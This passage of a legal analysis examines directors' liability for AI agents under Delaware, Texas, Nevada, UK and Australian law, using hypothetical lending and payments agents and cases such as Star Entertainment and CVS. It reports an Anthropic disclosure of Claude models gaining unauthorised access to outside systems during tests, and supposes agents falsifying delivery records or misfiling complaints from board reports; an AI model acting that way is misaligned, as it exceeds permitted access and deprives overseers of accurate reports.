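Most losses from AI agents would probably count as business risk. When Glasscock decided the SolarWinds case, failing to oversee business risk had never been enough to make directors liable. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's (2022) summary of the ruling, Delaware courts had found a close enough connection between the board and the harm only where directors failed to oversee compliance with positive law and the company then broke it. If an agent deletes a customer database or pays the wrong supplier, the company may lose a great deal of money without breaking any statute.

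Shareholders must also show that directors acted in bad faith. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), on the second Boeing case, concludes that a shareholder has to plead "fairly extreme facts" to avoid dismissal. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) notes that the warning directors ignored must also closely relate to the harm that followed. This may be especially hard to show with agents because they fail in such varied ways. For example, a report that a coding agent deleted files would not warn directors that another agent was discriminating against borrowers.

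Exculpation covers much of the remaining liability, including liability for a hurried and careless decision to approve an agent. Coleman and colleagues urge boards to act now, but they agree that Delaware law does not punish "flawed technology, failed investments or imperfect outcomes". They expect shareholders to try to portray technical failures as misconduct by directors.

The law professor Pierluigi Matera accepts parts of both arguments. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that AI can become mission-critical, but that it changes the relevant evidence rather than the standard of bad faith. Directors do not need to understand how a model works, but they should be able to show that they chose it carefully, had someone check it and later revisited the decision. Their right to rely on experts does not allow them to trust a vendor blindly.

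Meson and Skadden disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Meson is mostly about which risks the duty of oversight covers, and Skadden is mostly about how badly directors must behave to breach it. A board can owe this duty from the day an agent starts work and satisfy it with a modest, genuine effort. Meson's claim that exposure to liability begins before deployment is still too strong, because an unused agent has caused no loss and a shareholder would have no damages to recover.

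The opacity of AI models could help either directors or the plaintiffs suing them. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) point out in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that it makes AI harder to monitor and the causes of an incident harder to find. Directors could reasonably say that nobody saw the problem coming. That would be harder to argue if they had let an agent keep making thousands of decisions after managers told them that nobody could explain those decisions.

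### Laws that an agent can break

A shareholder's chances of holding directors liable depend heavily on whether the agent broke a law. The United States has no general federal statute on how companies must govern AI, but older statutes apply to a company's actions whether or not it uses software to carry them out.

Discrimination law is the most obvious example. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employment, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. The lending law also requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons, and Meson notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that there is no exception for new technology. A lender whose agent cannot give the true reason for a refusal therefore has a legal problem even if the refusal was sensible.

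*Mobley v. Workday* may determine whether software suppliers share responsibility for automated hiring decisions. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and got none of them. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was a software supplier, not an employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025 the court conditionally certified a nationwide collective action over age discrimination, which allows other applicants to join.

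Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. If Mobley's theory succeeds, vendors will face claims that they could once leave to the employers who buy their software. It would do little to protect those employers, because Workday can be their agent only if they are its principals, and they remain bound by the same statutes.

Consumer protection law is broader and vaguer. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and Meson cites the commission's action against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, for poorly testing and monitoring another firm's facial recognition system. States have their own versions. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a settlement with Earnest, which allegedly failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-white and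 non-citizen applicants.

DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) adds that Earnest's models helped decide who could borrow, on what terms and at what price, and that the company must now maintain a detailed governance structure. The state alleged disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so a lender may have more to fear from a state than from a federal agency.

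Privacy law matters wherever agents can read personal records. An agent that answers patients' questions could send one patient's test results to another, and the hospital would have to treat this as a possible breach of the federal health privacy rules. Banks have comparable duties under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. In both settings the agent needs access to the records to do its job, so a violation may occur without an unauthorised login.

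A growing number of state and local laws deal with automated decisions directly, and they differ on what a company must do wrong:

- **Illinois** has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants, whatever the employer intended.
- **Texas** has prohibited companies since the same month from deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone do not prove that intent, so the law is much narrower than the one in Illinois.
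- **New York City** requires an independent bias audit of automated tools used in hiring and promotion.
- **California** has privacy regulations that give people rights to notice, access and sometimes an opt-out when software makes significant decisions about them. Businesses already using such software have until January 2027 to comply.
- **Colorado** passed a broader act in 2024, which Akin describes as requiring risk management, documentation and impact assessments for "high-risk" systems. Legislators have repeatedly revisited it, so a company should check the current text and start date.

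The Californian rules also offer a useful definition of human involvement. According to Akin, the rules don't apply if a person understands the software's output, analyses it independently alongside other information, and has authority to change the decision. An employee who approves 400 of an agent's refusals a day by clicking a button would probably not meet that definition. Fines are up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if it is intentional, and can add up quickly if an agent makes the same mistake thousands of times. But much of a lender's customer data falls outside these rules because federal financial privacy law already covers it.

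In the European Union, Article 26 of the AI Act requires companies that deploy high-risk AI to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and tell workers and other affected people that the system is in use. High-risk uses include assessing whether a person is creditworthy and screening job applicants. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

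These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike NIS2 and DORA, the AI Act places these duties on the company and does not single out its board.

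Meson describes NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework as effectively mandatory, because regulators, customers and perhaps courts will measure companies against it. That may prove right in negligence suits. In a Delaware oversight case, following the framework would help directors show good faith, but ignoring it would not break the law, just as the stock exchange's cybersecurity guide did not bind SolarWinds.

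### A lender's agent in six cases

Suppose a Delaware company lends to consumers online. Its AI agent collects applicants' documents, checks their income, and approves or refuses loans of up to $20,000 without human approval. Over nine months it wrongly refuses 6,000 people, costing the company $30 million.

In one version, the agent misreads payslips because a payroll company has changed their layout. The lender loses good customers and the interest they would have paid, but breaks no law. In the other, the agent treats government benefits as unreliable and does not count them as income. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating against applicants because their income comes from public assistance, so the lender pays the $30 million in penalties and compensation.

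The table shows how the Court of Chancery would probably rule on the directors' motion to dismiss a shareholder's derivative suit. The predictions assume that the shareholder did not first ask the board to sue and has obtained the minutes, that the same directors served throughout, and that the charter has an exculpation clause.

| The board's conduct | No law broken: misread payslips | Law broken: benefits not counted |
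|---|---|---|
| It had no reports | Probably dismissed, because this is a business risk | Probably survives, if the board had no way to hear about lending compliance |
| It ignored reports | Probably dismissed, but the least certain of the six | Very probably survives, if the reports revealed the violation |
| It received reports and acted | Almost certainly dismissed | Probably dismissed, unless the directors chose to let the violation continue |

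The absence of reports matters most in the benefits case. Obeying lending law is about as central to a lender as food safety was to Blue Bell. If the minutes show no committee, no schedule and no reports on lending compliance, a court could infer that the directors never tried to oversee it. But a licensed lender would usually have a compliance officer who reports to the board on fair lending. If those reports failed to mention the agent, the directors would look more like the AmSouth directors in *Stone v. Ritter*, who had a reporting system that did not work, and the claim would probably fail.

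With the misread payslips, the shareholder could reasonably argue that the risk is mission-critical because deciding whom to lend to is the company's entire business. The claim would probably still fail, because the risk is a business risk.

If the board ignored reports, the outcome could depend on how those reports were worded. Suppose the compliance chief tells the directors that the agent is refusing to count benefits and that this violates federal law. The directors leave it running because they expect applicants who receive benefits to default more often. This is the clearest example of bad faith in the table. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the eXp case. If the report says only that refusals are running above forecast, the directors have at most a yellow flag.

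The misread payslips are harder to classify if the directors knew about them. The definition of a red flag in the second Boeing case includes warnings of serious harm to the company as well as warnings of illegality. If the directors received a report that the agent was turning away good customers and losing more than $3 million a month, and did not respond for six months, that might fit the definition. A judge would more likely call their inaction terrible management, and the exculpation clause protects them from claims of that kind. Still, a shareholder who wanted to test whether business risk can ever support an oversight claim would look for facts like these.

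Directors who acted on the reports do not have to show that their remedy worked. If they ordered a correction in April and the agent went wrong again in June, the Boeing ruling would protect them as long as they were still trying to fix the problem. They would be at greater risk of liability if they let the agent continue for a year while they looked for other revenue, as the Regions Bank directors allegedly did with an illegal practice. A court might be less patient with a gradual remedy for an agent than with the time Boeing needed to retrain its factory workers, because a lender can often suspend an agent in an afternoon and have people decide the applications.

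The categories are harder to tell apart if AI also prepares the board's reports. Suppose the lender uses a second AI system to sort complaints, and it files those about benefits under "general dissatisfaction". The directors see a quarterly report with no complaints of discrimination. Matera argues that they cannot consciously ignore a warning that never reached them, but his *Algorithmic Oversight* also identifies "second-order red flags", signs that the monitoring itself is failing. If a state attorney general has written to the board about 200 complaints, the directors have reason to investigate a report that still shows none. Directors who saw both the letter and the report and did nothing would move from the first row of the table towards the second.

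In the closest real case, Wells Fargo shareholders sued the bank's leaders over discriminatory hiring and lending. American Banker's *Wells Fargo settles lawsuit alleging hiring, lending discrimination* dates the complaint to 2024. Motley Rice, a law firm that represented the shareholders, describes the claim as inadequate oversight of mortgage lending. A federal judge approved a $110 million settlement in May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo’s $110 Million Discrimination Settlement is Approved* (2026), the bank must put $100 million into a mortgage assistance fund, and the directors' and officers' insurance pays the bank $10 million.

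The settlement shows that a shareholder can turn allegations of discriminatory lending into an oversight claim worth settling, but it did not establish that any director acted in bad faith. Published accounts also do not attribute the loan decisions to AI. Most of the $110 million came from the company on whose behalf the shareholders had sued, not from the directors' side.

### Costs that need no oversight judgment

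Poor oversight of AI can lead to claims against directors and their companies even if no court finds a breach of the duty of oversight. The most developed of these claims is a securities suit. Under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, investors can sue over a misleading statement about something important if the speaker knew it was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. The claim belongs to the investors, so they do not have to ask the board to sue first, and an exculpation clause gives no protection against it. Investors usually sue the company and the executives who spoke for it. Outside directors are at greater risk if they signed the document containing the statement.

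A current case concerns CVS, which uses AI in its health insurance business. Investors allege that the company used AI and prior authorisation, which requires an insurer's approval before treatment, to deny claims improperly and cut costs. BLB&G, a law firm for the investors, alleges that algorithms targeted requests for expensive care after a hospital stay. CVS told the market that its results came from other factors, such as strong underlying performance.

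On 27 August 2026 Judge Margaret Garnett dismissed part of the case but let the rest proceed. BFA (2026), which represents the investors, quotes her observation that prior authorisations and automated reviews had produced "a whopping $1.1 billion in savings", while CVS named other factors as the main reasons for its success. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports that the surviving claims concern half-truths. CVS allegedly left out an important part of the explanation for its profits, so the claims do not depend on it having boasted about its AI.

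Companies are more often accused of "AI washing", or exaggerating what their AI can do. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a decision in which Chancellor McCormick refused to treat such claims as harmless sales talk. A company may be liable for fraud if it presents its AI as a working product to attract investment when the AI does not work.

Coleman and colleagues point out that the same board records can determine the outcome of both kinds of case. If the lender's technology chief tells the directors that people review 5% of the agent's decisions, but the annual report says that people review all of them, the minutes show what the directors knew when the company published the false figure. Coleman and colleagues recommend that, before the company makes any public claim about AI, someone compare the claim with the latest internal assessment.

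Shareholders can also vote against directors. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, says in 2026 guidelines quoted by Akin that every company using AI should disclose the board's role in overseeing it. The firm may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders, even without proof of bad faith. These votes are a mild sanction, though, because an unopposed candidate can win with a single vote at companies that elect directors by plurality, and where a majority is necessary, the board can often refuse the loser's resignation. There is little public evidence so far of investors voting directors out over AI.

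Insurance may matter more to directors personally. The company cannot reimburse them for damages in a derivative suit, so without a policy they would often have to pay a judgment from their own savings. The D&O Diary, discussing the Microsoft suit, explains that insurers are uneasy because a policy for directors and officers, which would not normally cover a company's copyright infringement, may cover a suit that blames the board for it. Insurers call such unplanned exposure "silent AI", and several have drafted exclusions for it.

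The D&O Diary expects insurers to struggle to impose these exclusions for now, because competition is strong and buyers can find policies without them. But the market moves in cycles, and a board could face new exclusions at its next renewal. An exclusion for claims about training data would leave the lender's directors covered, but one for any claim "arising from the use of artificial intelligence" could remove their cover in all six cases in the table. They might then have to pay their own lawyers even in the four cases that a court would probably dismiss.

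## How do directors' duties differ outside Delaware?

In Delaware, directors seldom pay damages for carelessness, because exculpation clauses protect them and an oversight claim requires bad faith. In Australia and the United Kingdom, a director can breach the law through carelessness alone, and the company cannot exempt its directors from liability in advance. An Australian regulator can also sue directors without waiting for a shareholder to do so. Texas and Nevada, by contrast, have made directors harder to sue than they are in Delaware.

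Directors' duties usually depend on where the company is incorporated, so the manufacturer's directors would not owe Australian duties merely because its agent pays suppliers in Sydney.

### The Star casino case

Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and officers to use the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position at a company in the same circumstances. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, can ask a court to fine people who breach this duty and ban them from managing corporations.

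In December 2022 ASIC sued 11 current and former directors and officers of Star Entertainment, a listed casino operator, alleging carelessness rather than bad faith. *Section 180 in action*, a commentary by the law firm Mallesons, notes that the case did not depend on whether Star itself had broken the law, a question that often decides oversight claims in Delaware.

The first of two problems was Star's dealings with junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to casinos. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), Star's turnover from the largest junket, Suncity, reached about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year. Suncity had its own gaming room, Salon 95, at the casino. The second problem involved China UnionPay cards, which UnionPay did not allow customers to use for gambling. Customers withdrew more than A$900 million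 from cash machines with these cards, and Star misled its bank about what the money was for.

The judge, Michael Lee, ruled differently on the executives and the board largely because they knew different things. Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, had reports from May 2018 in which KPMG rated the money-laundering risk as high and found that Star had no documented assessment of the risk from junkets. That month he received an email about suspicious cash dealings in Salon 95. He later learned of a warning letter from the bank and did not look into it.

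Paula Martin, the general counsel and company secretary, had a report stating that Suncity "clearly involves a number of criminal enterprises". According to HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026), she removed information about Suncity from a draft board paper. She also approved an email to the bank that Lee (2026) calls "badly misleading" in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*.

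The seven non-executive directors, who had no management jobs at Star, knew much less. Outside reviews in 2016 and 2017 had been favourable about Star's controls. Instead of the full KPMG reports, the board saw only summaries that left out the main deficiencies, and it heard that management had agreed actions in response. One junket operator had reportedly been detained in China over alleged money laundering, but this appeared in an appendix to a 235-page board pack, and the accompanying paper did not mention it.

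| Defendant | Finding | Fine | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven non-executive directors | No breach | None | None |
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | Breach in four of seven alleged instances | A$700,000 | 6 years |
| Paula Martin, general counsel | Breach in all three alleged instances | A$400,000 | 7 years |
| Gregory Hawkins, head of casinos | Admitted breach | A$180,000 | 18 months |
| Harry Theodore, finance chief | Admitted breach | A$60,000 | 9 months |

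*ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) counts the instances, and ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026) gives the penalties. Bekier and the general counsel must also pay 45% of ASIC's costs. Both are appealing. ASIC has accepted the result for the non-executive directors.

Two of the failed defences would matter to officers responsible for AI agents. One was Australia's business judgment rule, which Bekier relied on for his handling of the junkets. Lee rejected this defence because Bekier's own evidence was that he had not considered the matter, so he had made no judgment for the rule to protect. A finance chief who never considered whether an agent should keep its permissions would have the same difficulty.

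The general counsel argued that informing the board was the chief executive's job. Lee held that the general counsel had to speak up herself, because she knew of serious risks and reported directly to the chair, and that her duty was not limited to what the board had asked for. On that reasoning, a chief risk officer who knows that an agent is falsifying delivery records could not safely wait for the audit committee to ask about it.

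### What the court expected directors to ask

Australian directors may rely on what managers tell them without checking it, but must enquire once they know something that would make a prudent director suspicious. They are also responsible for what they would have noticed if they had taken care. A much weaker warning can therefore create a duty to act in Australia than in Delaware, where a red flag has to be so clear that ignoring it implies bad faith.

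Star's directors argued that they could not realistically read and absorb such long board packs. Lee rejected this because a board can control how much it receives and in what form. He accepted that AI might help directors with their papers, preferably under a formal policy, but said the duty "requires informed human judgment".

He also felt "a sense of disquiet" about the minutes, which showed little sign that directors had pressed managers on whether the business was lawful and ethical, or insisted on explanations where the risks were obvious. He named one exception, a director who questioned how Star assessed a junket's credit and the commercial arrangements behind it. In the penalty judgment, Lee warned that clearing the non-executives did not mean he endorsed how the board had worked.

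Lee expected good directors to ask these questions, but he did not find that failing to ask them was a breach. *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* (Furness, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains that ASIC had to show that a reasonable director with the same information would have taken the particular steps it alleged. ASIC also argued that the executives had withheld information from the board, which made it harder to blame the board for not acting. ASIC might do better against directors who had received a plain warning.

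Lee expected Star's directors to be particularly vigilant because the company ran a casino, a business with obvious risks and a licence it could lose. A court would probably expect directors to ask more questions about an agent that approves loans than about one that schedules meetings.

### What ASIC has said about agents

ASIC does not appear to have sued any director over an AI agent, but it has told boards to pay attention to AI agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC releases key issues outlook for 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator is particularly concerned about agentic AI because it can plan and act independently.

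In *It's tough being a director*, a March 2026 speech, ASIC chair Longo called agentic AI "an inflection point in how organisations manage risk". He said that autonomous decisions could cause new harms and that existing gaps in governance could make the new risks worse. He said every board should discuss its use of AI and decide how much risk to accept, and that ASIC would keep bringing cases about directors' responsibilities even when it was unsure of winning.

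In May, ASIC's *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026) gave boards more specific advice. It tells them not to rely only on assurances and to look for test results, audit findings, lessons from incidents and independent validation. The letter concerns attackers who use AI, but this advice would also suit oversight of companies' own agents. iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts* reports that the regulator will also examine how banks use AI, focusing on emerging uses.

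None of this is a new legal duty, but ASIC could use its warnings in court to argue that a reasonable director would have known of the risk.

### Carelessness in the United Kingdom

Three sections of the Companies Act 2006 matter most when a British board approves an agent:

- **Section 172** requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for its shareholders as a whole. They must have regard to employees, suppliers, customers and the long term, among other things.
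- **Section 173** requires them to exercise independent judgment. They may take advice from a vendor or consultant, but cannot leave the decision to one.
- **Section 174** requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. A court asks what it could reasonably expect of anyone doing that director's job, and expects more of a director who has special knowledge.

A former software engineer on the manufacturer's board might therefore have to spot a weakness in an agent's permissions that a retired banker could miss. The banker would still have to meet the minimum standard. Section 232 voids any provision that exempts directors from liability to the company for negligence, so British companies cannot copy Delaware's exculpation clauses, though they can buy insurance for their directors.

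Directors still rarely face such claims, because they owe these duties to the company, and its board usually decides whether to sue. A shareholder can bring a derivative claim for negligence, but only with a court's permission, and the court must refuse if a director trying to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim. In 2023 the High Court refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental charity with a small shareholding in Shell, sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. The court was unwilling to interfere with how the directors had balanced competing commercial considerations. A claim is more likely after a takeover or insolvency, when a new owner or a liquidator controls the company.

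Longo told Australian directors that they would not see a regulator bring such cases in the UK or the US. The British government can, however, ask a court to disqualify unfit directors, as it did after the bank Barings collapsed in 1995. One trader, Nick Leeson, had lost £827 million while also running the office that settled his trades. The court disqualified directors who had failed to supervise him, holding that directors may delegate work but must still supervise it. An AI agent in accounts payable that confirms deliveries, edits bank details and releases payments would likewise combine jobs that companies normally separate so that nobody checks their own work.

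Financial regulators can also fine individual managers. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its main technology supplier properly.

### Challenging the decision to adopt agents

Best-interests duties like the one in section 172 exist across the common-law world. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* compares several versions and finds that the duty is flexible enough to cover AI but rarely enforced. Where the law puts shareholders first, a board that replaces staff with agents to cut costs complies with the duty. Some countries let directors give employees more weight, but employees have very few ways to enforce the duty. Directors are more exposed to liability if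 they approve exaggerated claims about the company's AI. Otherwise, a decision to adopt agents is largely beyond challenge under the duty.

This is convincing for the decision to adopt an agent, since the British test depends mainly on what directors honestly believed. But the article mainly covers adoption and its effects on employees, not the duty of care or the supervision of agents already in use. A board could have excellent reasons for buying the accounts-payable agent and then ignore a report that it was paying the wrong suppliers. A claim over that failure would have little basis in section 172 but could be supported by the duty of care in section 174. The distinction matters even more in Australia, where ASIC can enforce the duty of care without the support of any shareholder or employee.

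### Are controls on agents material?

The UK Corporate Governance Code applies to many companies listed in London, wherever they are incorporated. Under Provision 29, a board should monitor the company's risk management and internal controls, and review them at least once a year. It should declare in the annual report whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, describe any that were not, and explain what it is doing about them.

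The provision applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so most of the first declarations will appear in 2027. A company must comply or explain why it has not, so the provision is not binding law as section 174 is. Investors might still sue over a declaration that directors knew was false.

The Code leaves each board to decide which controls are material. The Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the Code, suggests in its guidance that boards consider controls over fraud, important external reporting, threats to the business and new technologies such as AI. Not every control on an AI agent is material, however, and a limit on how many marketing emails an agent can draft normally would not be.

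The accounts-payable agent is a stronger candidate. Each payment it makes on its own is below $25,000, but if it made 40,000 payments a year averaging $8,000, it would send out $320 million. A rule that only a person may change suppliers' bank details would protect all of that money from fraud. The board would probably have treated this rule as material when clerks made the payments, and it has no reason to stop now that an agent makes them.

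Sometimes the agent is itself the control, as when the manufacturer relies on it to compare invoices with orders and deliveries. The board then has to know how reliably it does so. An auditor would have to test this on a sample of runs, not just inspect the agent's settings. If the vendor replaces the underlying model in October, tests from March would be poor evidence for a declaration about 31 December.

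### Texas and Nevada

Texas wrote the business judgment rule into its corporation law for listed companies in May 2025, through Senate Bill 29. A shareholder suing a director must overcome the rule's presumptions and also prove that the director's breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

The statute also lets these companies block derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a minimum stake, which each company can set as high as 3% of its stock. Tesla set its minimum at 3% within days, when a stake of that size was worth more than $30 billion. If the manufacturer were worth $2 billion and set the same minimum, a shareholder would need $60 million of its stock to sue. Few of the individuals and small pension funds that bring oversight suits own that much.

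It is less clear how Texas courts would treat a board that had no reporting system. In Delaware, a conscious failure to create one is bad faith even if the directors knew of no violation. A Texas shareholder would have to persuade the court that the same failure was intentional misconduct.

Nevada protected directors strongly even before its 2025 amendments. Its statute excuses them from damages unless their breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, even if the company's charter has no such clause. In *Chur* (2020), a case about a failed insurer, the Nevada Supreme Court held that gross negligence was not enough for liability and that a claimant had to show the directors knew their conduct was wrongful. The 2025 amendments, in Assembly Bill 239, mostly concern other matters. They narrow the duties of controlling shareholders and let companies require that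 a judge, instead of a jury, hear internal disputes.

Neither state can protect a company from federal discrimination law, or its directors from investors' claims under federal securities law.

### One payment fraud under five laws

Suppose the manufacturer's internal auditor tells the audit committee that the accounts-payable agent can change suppliers' bank details. The finance chief replies that the team is looking into it. Nobody asks for a deadline, and the subject does not come up again. Four months later, a fraudster uses a forged email to redirect 150 payments averaging $20,000. The company loses $3 million, but it has not broken any law.

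The table assumes that the company is listed, solvent and, in Delaware, has an exculpation clause.

| Place of incorporation | Who could sue the committee's members | Fault required | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | The company, or a shareholder on its behalf | Bad faith | Probably dismissed |
| Texas | The same, but the shareholder may need up to 3% of the stock | Fraud, intentional misconduct, knowing illegality or an act beyond the company's powers | Almost certainly dismissed |
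| Nevada | The company, or a shareholder on its behalf | Intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing illegality | Almost certainly dismissed |
| United Kingdom | The company, or a shareholder with a court's permission | Carelessness | Arguable breach, but a claim is unlikely |
| Australia | ASIC, the company, or a shareholder with a court's permission | Carelessness | Arguable breach, with a real chance of a case |

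The Australian committee would be in a worse position than Star's non-executives because it heard the warning directly. It could argue that it had no reason to doubt the finance chief's promise to act. That argument might succeed after one month but would be less persuasive after four, particularly if removing the permission would have taken an afternoon. If the warning had appeared only in an appendix to a long report, the committee would have a much better defence.

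Under Australian law, the finance chief would be at greater risk than the committee, because the finance chief knew about the weakness and was responsible for fixing it.

A single corporate group can be subject to several of these laws. If the Delaware manufacturer runs its Australian business through a local subsidiary, the subsidiary's directors owe duties under section 180, even if they are employees who had no say in choosing the agent. They would need to know what the agent can do with the subsidiary's money and whom to ask at head office to stop it.

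## What should a company find out about an agent's vendor?

The manufacturer bought its accounts-payable agent from a firm that probably built only part of it. Several companies usually contribute to an agent, and each knows things about it that the others don't. The buyer has to find out who they are, get evidence of how the agent behaves, and sign a contract that lets the buyer keep checking. Courts have so far mostly held companies responsible for what their AI does, even when another firm supplied it.

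### The firms behind one agent

Suppose the manufacturer bought the agent from its accounting software supplier. That supplier resells a product from a smaller firm, the agent builder, which wrote the agent's standing instructions and chose its tools. The builder rents the model from a developer such as OpenAI. The agent reaches the mailbox and the bank through connectors, small programs that link it to other systems, and some of the connectors come from other firms.

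| Firm | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, new versions, when an old version is withdrawn | What the agent is for and which tools it has |
| Agent builder | Standing instructions, choice of model, available tools | How the developer trained the model; each customer's data |
| Software reseller | Price, support, usually the contract | How the agent works |
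| Makers of connected tools | What each connector can do and how it logs in | What the agent will ask the connector to do |
| Deploying company | Permissions and approval limits | The model's known faults, unless somebody passes them on |

Many vendors depend on the same few model developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that almost all of the 30 agents it covers ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models at the end of 2025. A company that buys a second agent to check the first should therefore ask whether both use the same model. Twenty of the 30 also supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol makes it easy to add a tool that nobody examined before the sale.

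HubSpot's Breeze, one of the Index's case studies, lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. The platform automatically selects an OpenAI model, which the customer cannot inspect. The customer decides what the agent does and which actions need approval, so HubSpot cannot foresee every use. The Index warns that buyers who rely only on documentation about the model may get false assurance about the agent.

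Even if none of the firms behaves badly, a necessary check can end up being no firm's responsibility. Suppose the developer releases a new model, the builder adopts it because it scores higher on tests, and the agent starts approving invoices that have no delivery note. The developer did not know that delivery notes mattered. The builder had not changed its instructions, which the old model had followed. The reseller had no part in the switch, and the manufacturer did not know about it. Nobody had tested the new model with the old instructions on the manufacturer's invoices.

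Developers also lose track of what happens in systems that other firms set up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

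Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August, when it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Because the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to released models, the incidents are weak evidence about a commercial agent, though they are better evidence that a vendor may learn of an incident seven months late.

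### How far directors may rely on others

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects them when they rely in good faith on an outsider, provided they reasonably believe the matter is within the outsider's professional or expert competence and the company, or someone acting for it, chose the outsider with reasonable care. Section 172 gives directors similar protection when they rely on others' figures to declare a dividend.

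In 2000 the Delaware Supreme Court explained how a shareholder can defeat this defence, in a case about the roughly $140 million that Disney paid its departing president, Michael Ovitz, under a contract the board had approved with an expert's help. The shareholder can show that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, did not rely in good faith, could not reasonably have thought the subject was within the expert's competence, or were at fault for choosing the expert carelessly. The defence also fails if the directors missed something so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent, even if they chose the expert well.

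A vendor's sales assurance meets these conditions poorly. The company chose the vendor's product but did not select the salesperson as an adviser, and the salesperson earns more if the board says yes. The vendor may also have no expertise on the question the board most needs answered, which is how often this agent would mishandle this company's invoices, because it has never seen those invoices. Many assurances, such as "enterprise-grade security", are also too vague to rely on because they make no specific claim that could turn out to be false.

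Under Section 141(e), a signed report by the vendor's engineers on how the agent stores its logs could still count as expert information, since they know that subject well. It is safer, though, for the manufacturer's head of security to examine the vendor's evidence, test some of it and report to the audit committee, whose members can then rely on their own officer. This works only if the officer has done the work. In the Trans Union case, the court refused to count the chief executive's 20-minute presentation as a report on which directors could rely, because he knew too little about the deal himself.

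Advisers with conflicts of interest have caused trouble before. The *Rural Metro* litigation concerned an investment bank that advised an ambulance company on its sale while trying to win the work of financing the buyer. Skadden (2014) writes that a conscientious director who relied on a carefully chosen financial adviser would seem to be fully protected, but that the court's ruling exposed a gap in the protection. Uebler, in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argues that even directors with a personal interest in a decision should be able to use reliance on an adviser as a defence. This is a proposal for how courts should read the statute, so a director who owns shares in the vendor would be unwise to depend on it.

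Exculpation clauses already spare most Delaware directors from paying damages for carelessness, so Section 141(e) adds less protection than its wording suggests. It is useful mainly where a company has no such clause or where directors need to show that they acted in good faith. It also covers only directors, so the finance chief who chose the vendor cannot invoke it.

Reliance can also go stale, which is why Matera, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, wants boards to revisit it.

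### When the misconduct happens at another company

A Delaware ruling from March 2026 limits what directors must find out about the companies they deal with. In 2023 B. Riley Financial, an investment bank, helped take Franchise Group, an owner of retail chains, private. It committed $216.5 million in equity. It also rolled earlier loans into a note of about $201 million, owed by a firm belonging to Brian Kahn, who ran Franchise Group and was a friend of B. Riley's founder. Months after the deal closed, prosecutors exposed a fraud at Prophecy, an asset manager Kahn had ties to, and news reports described Kahn as a co-conspirator. Franchise Group went bankrupt, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million.

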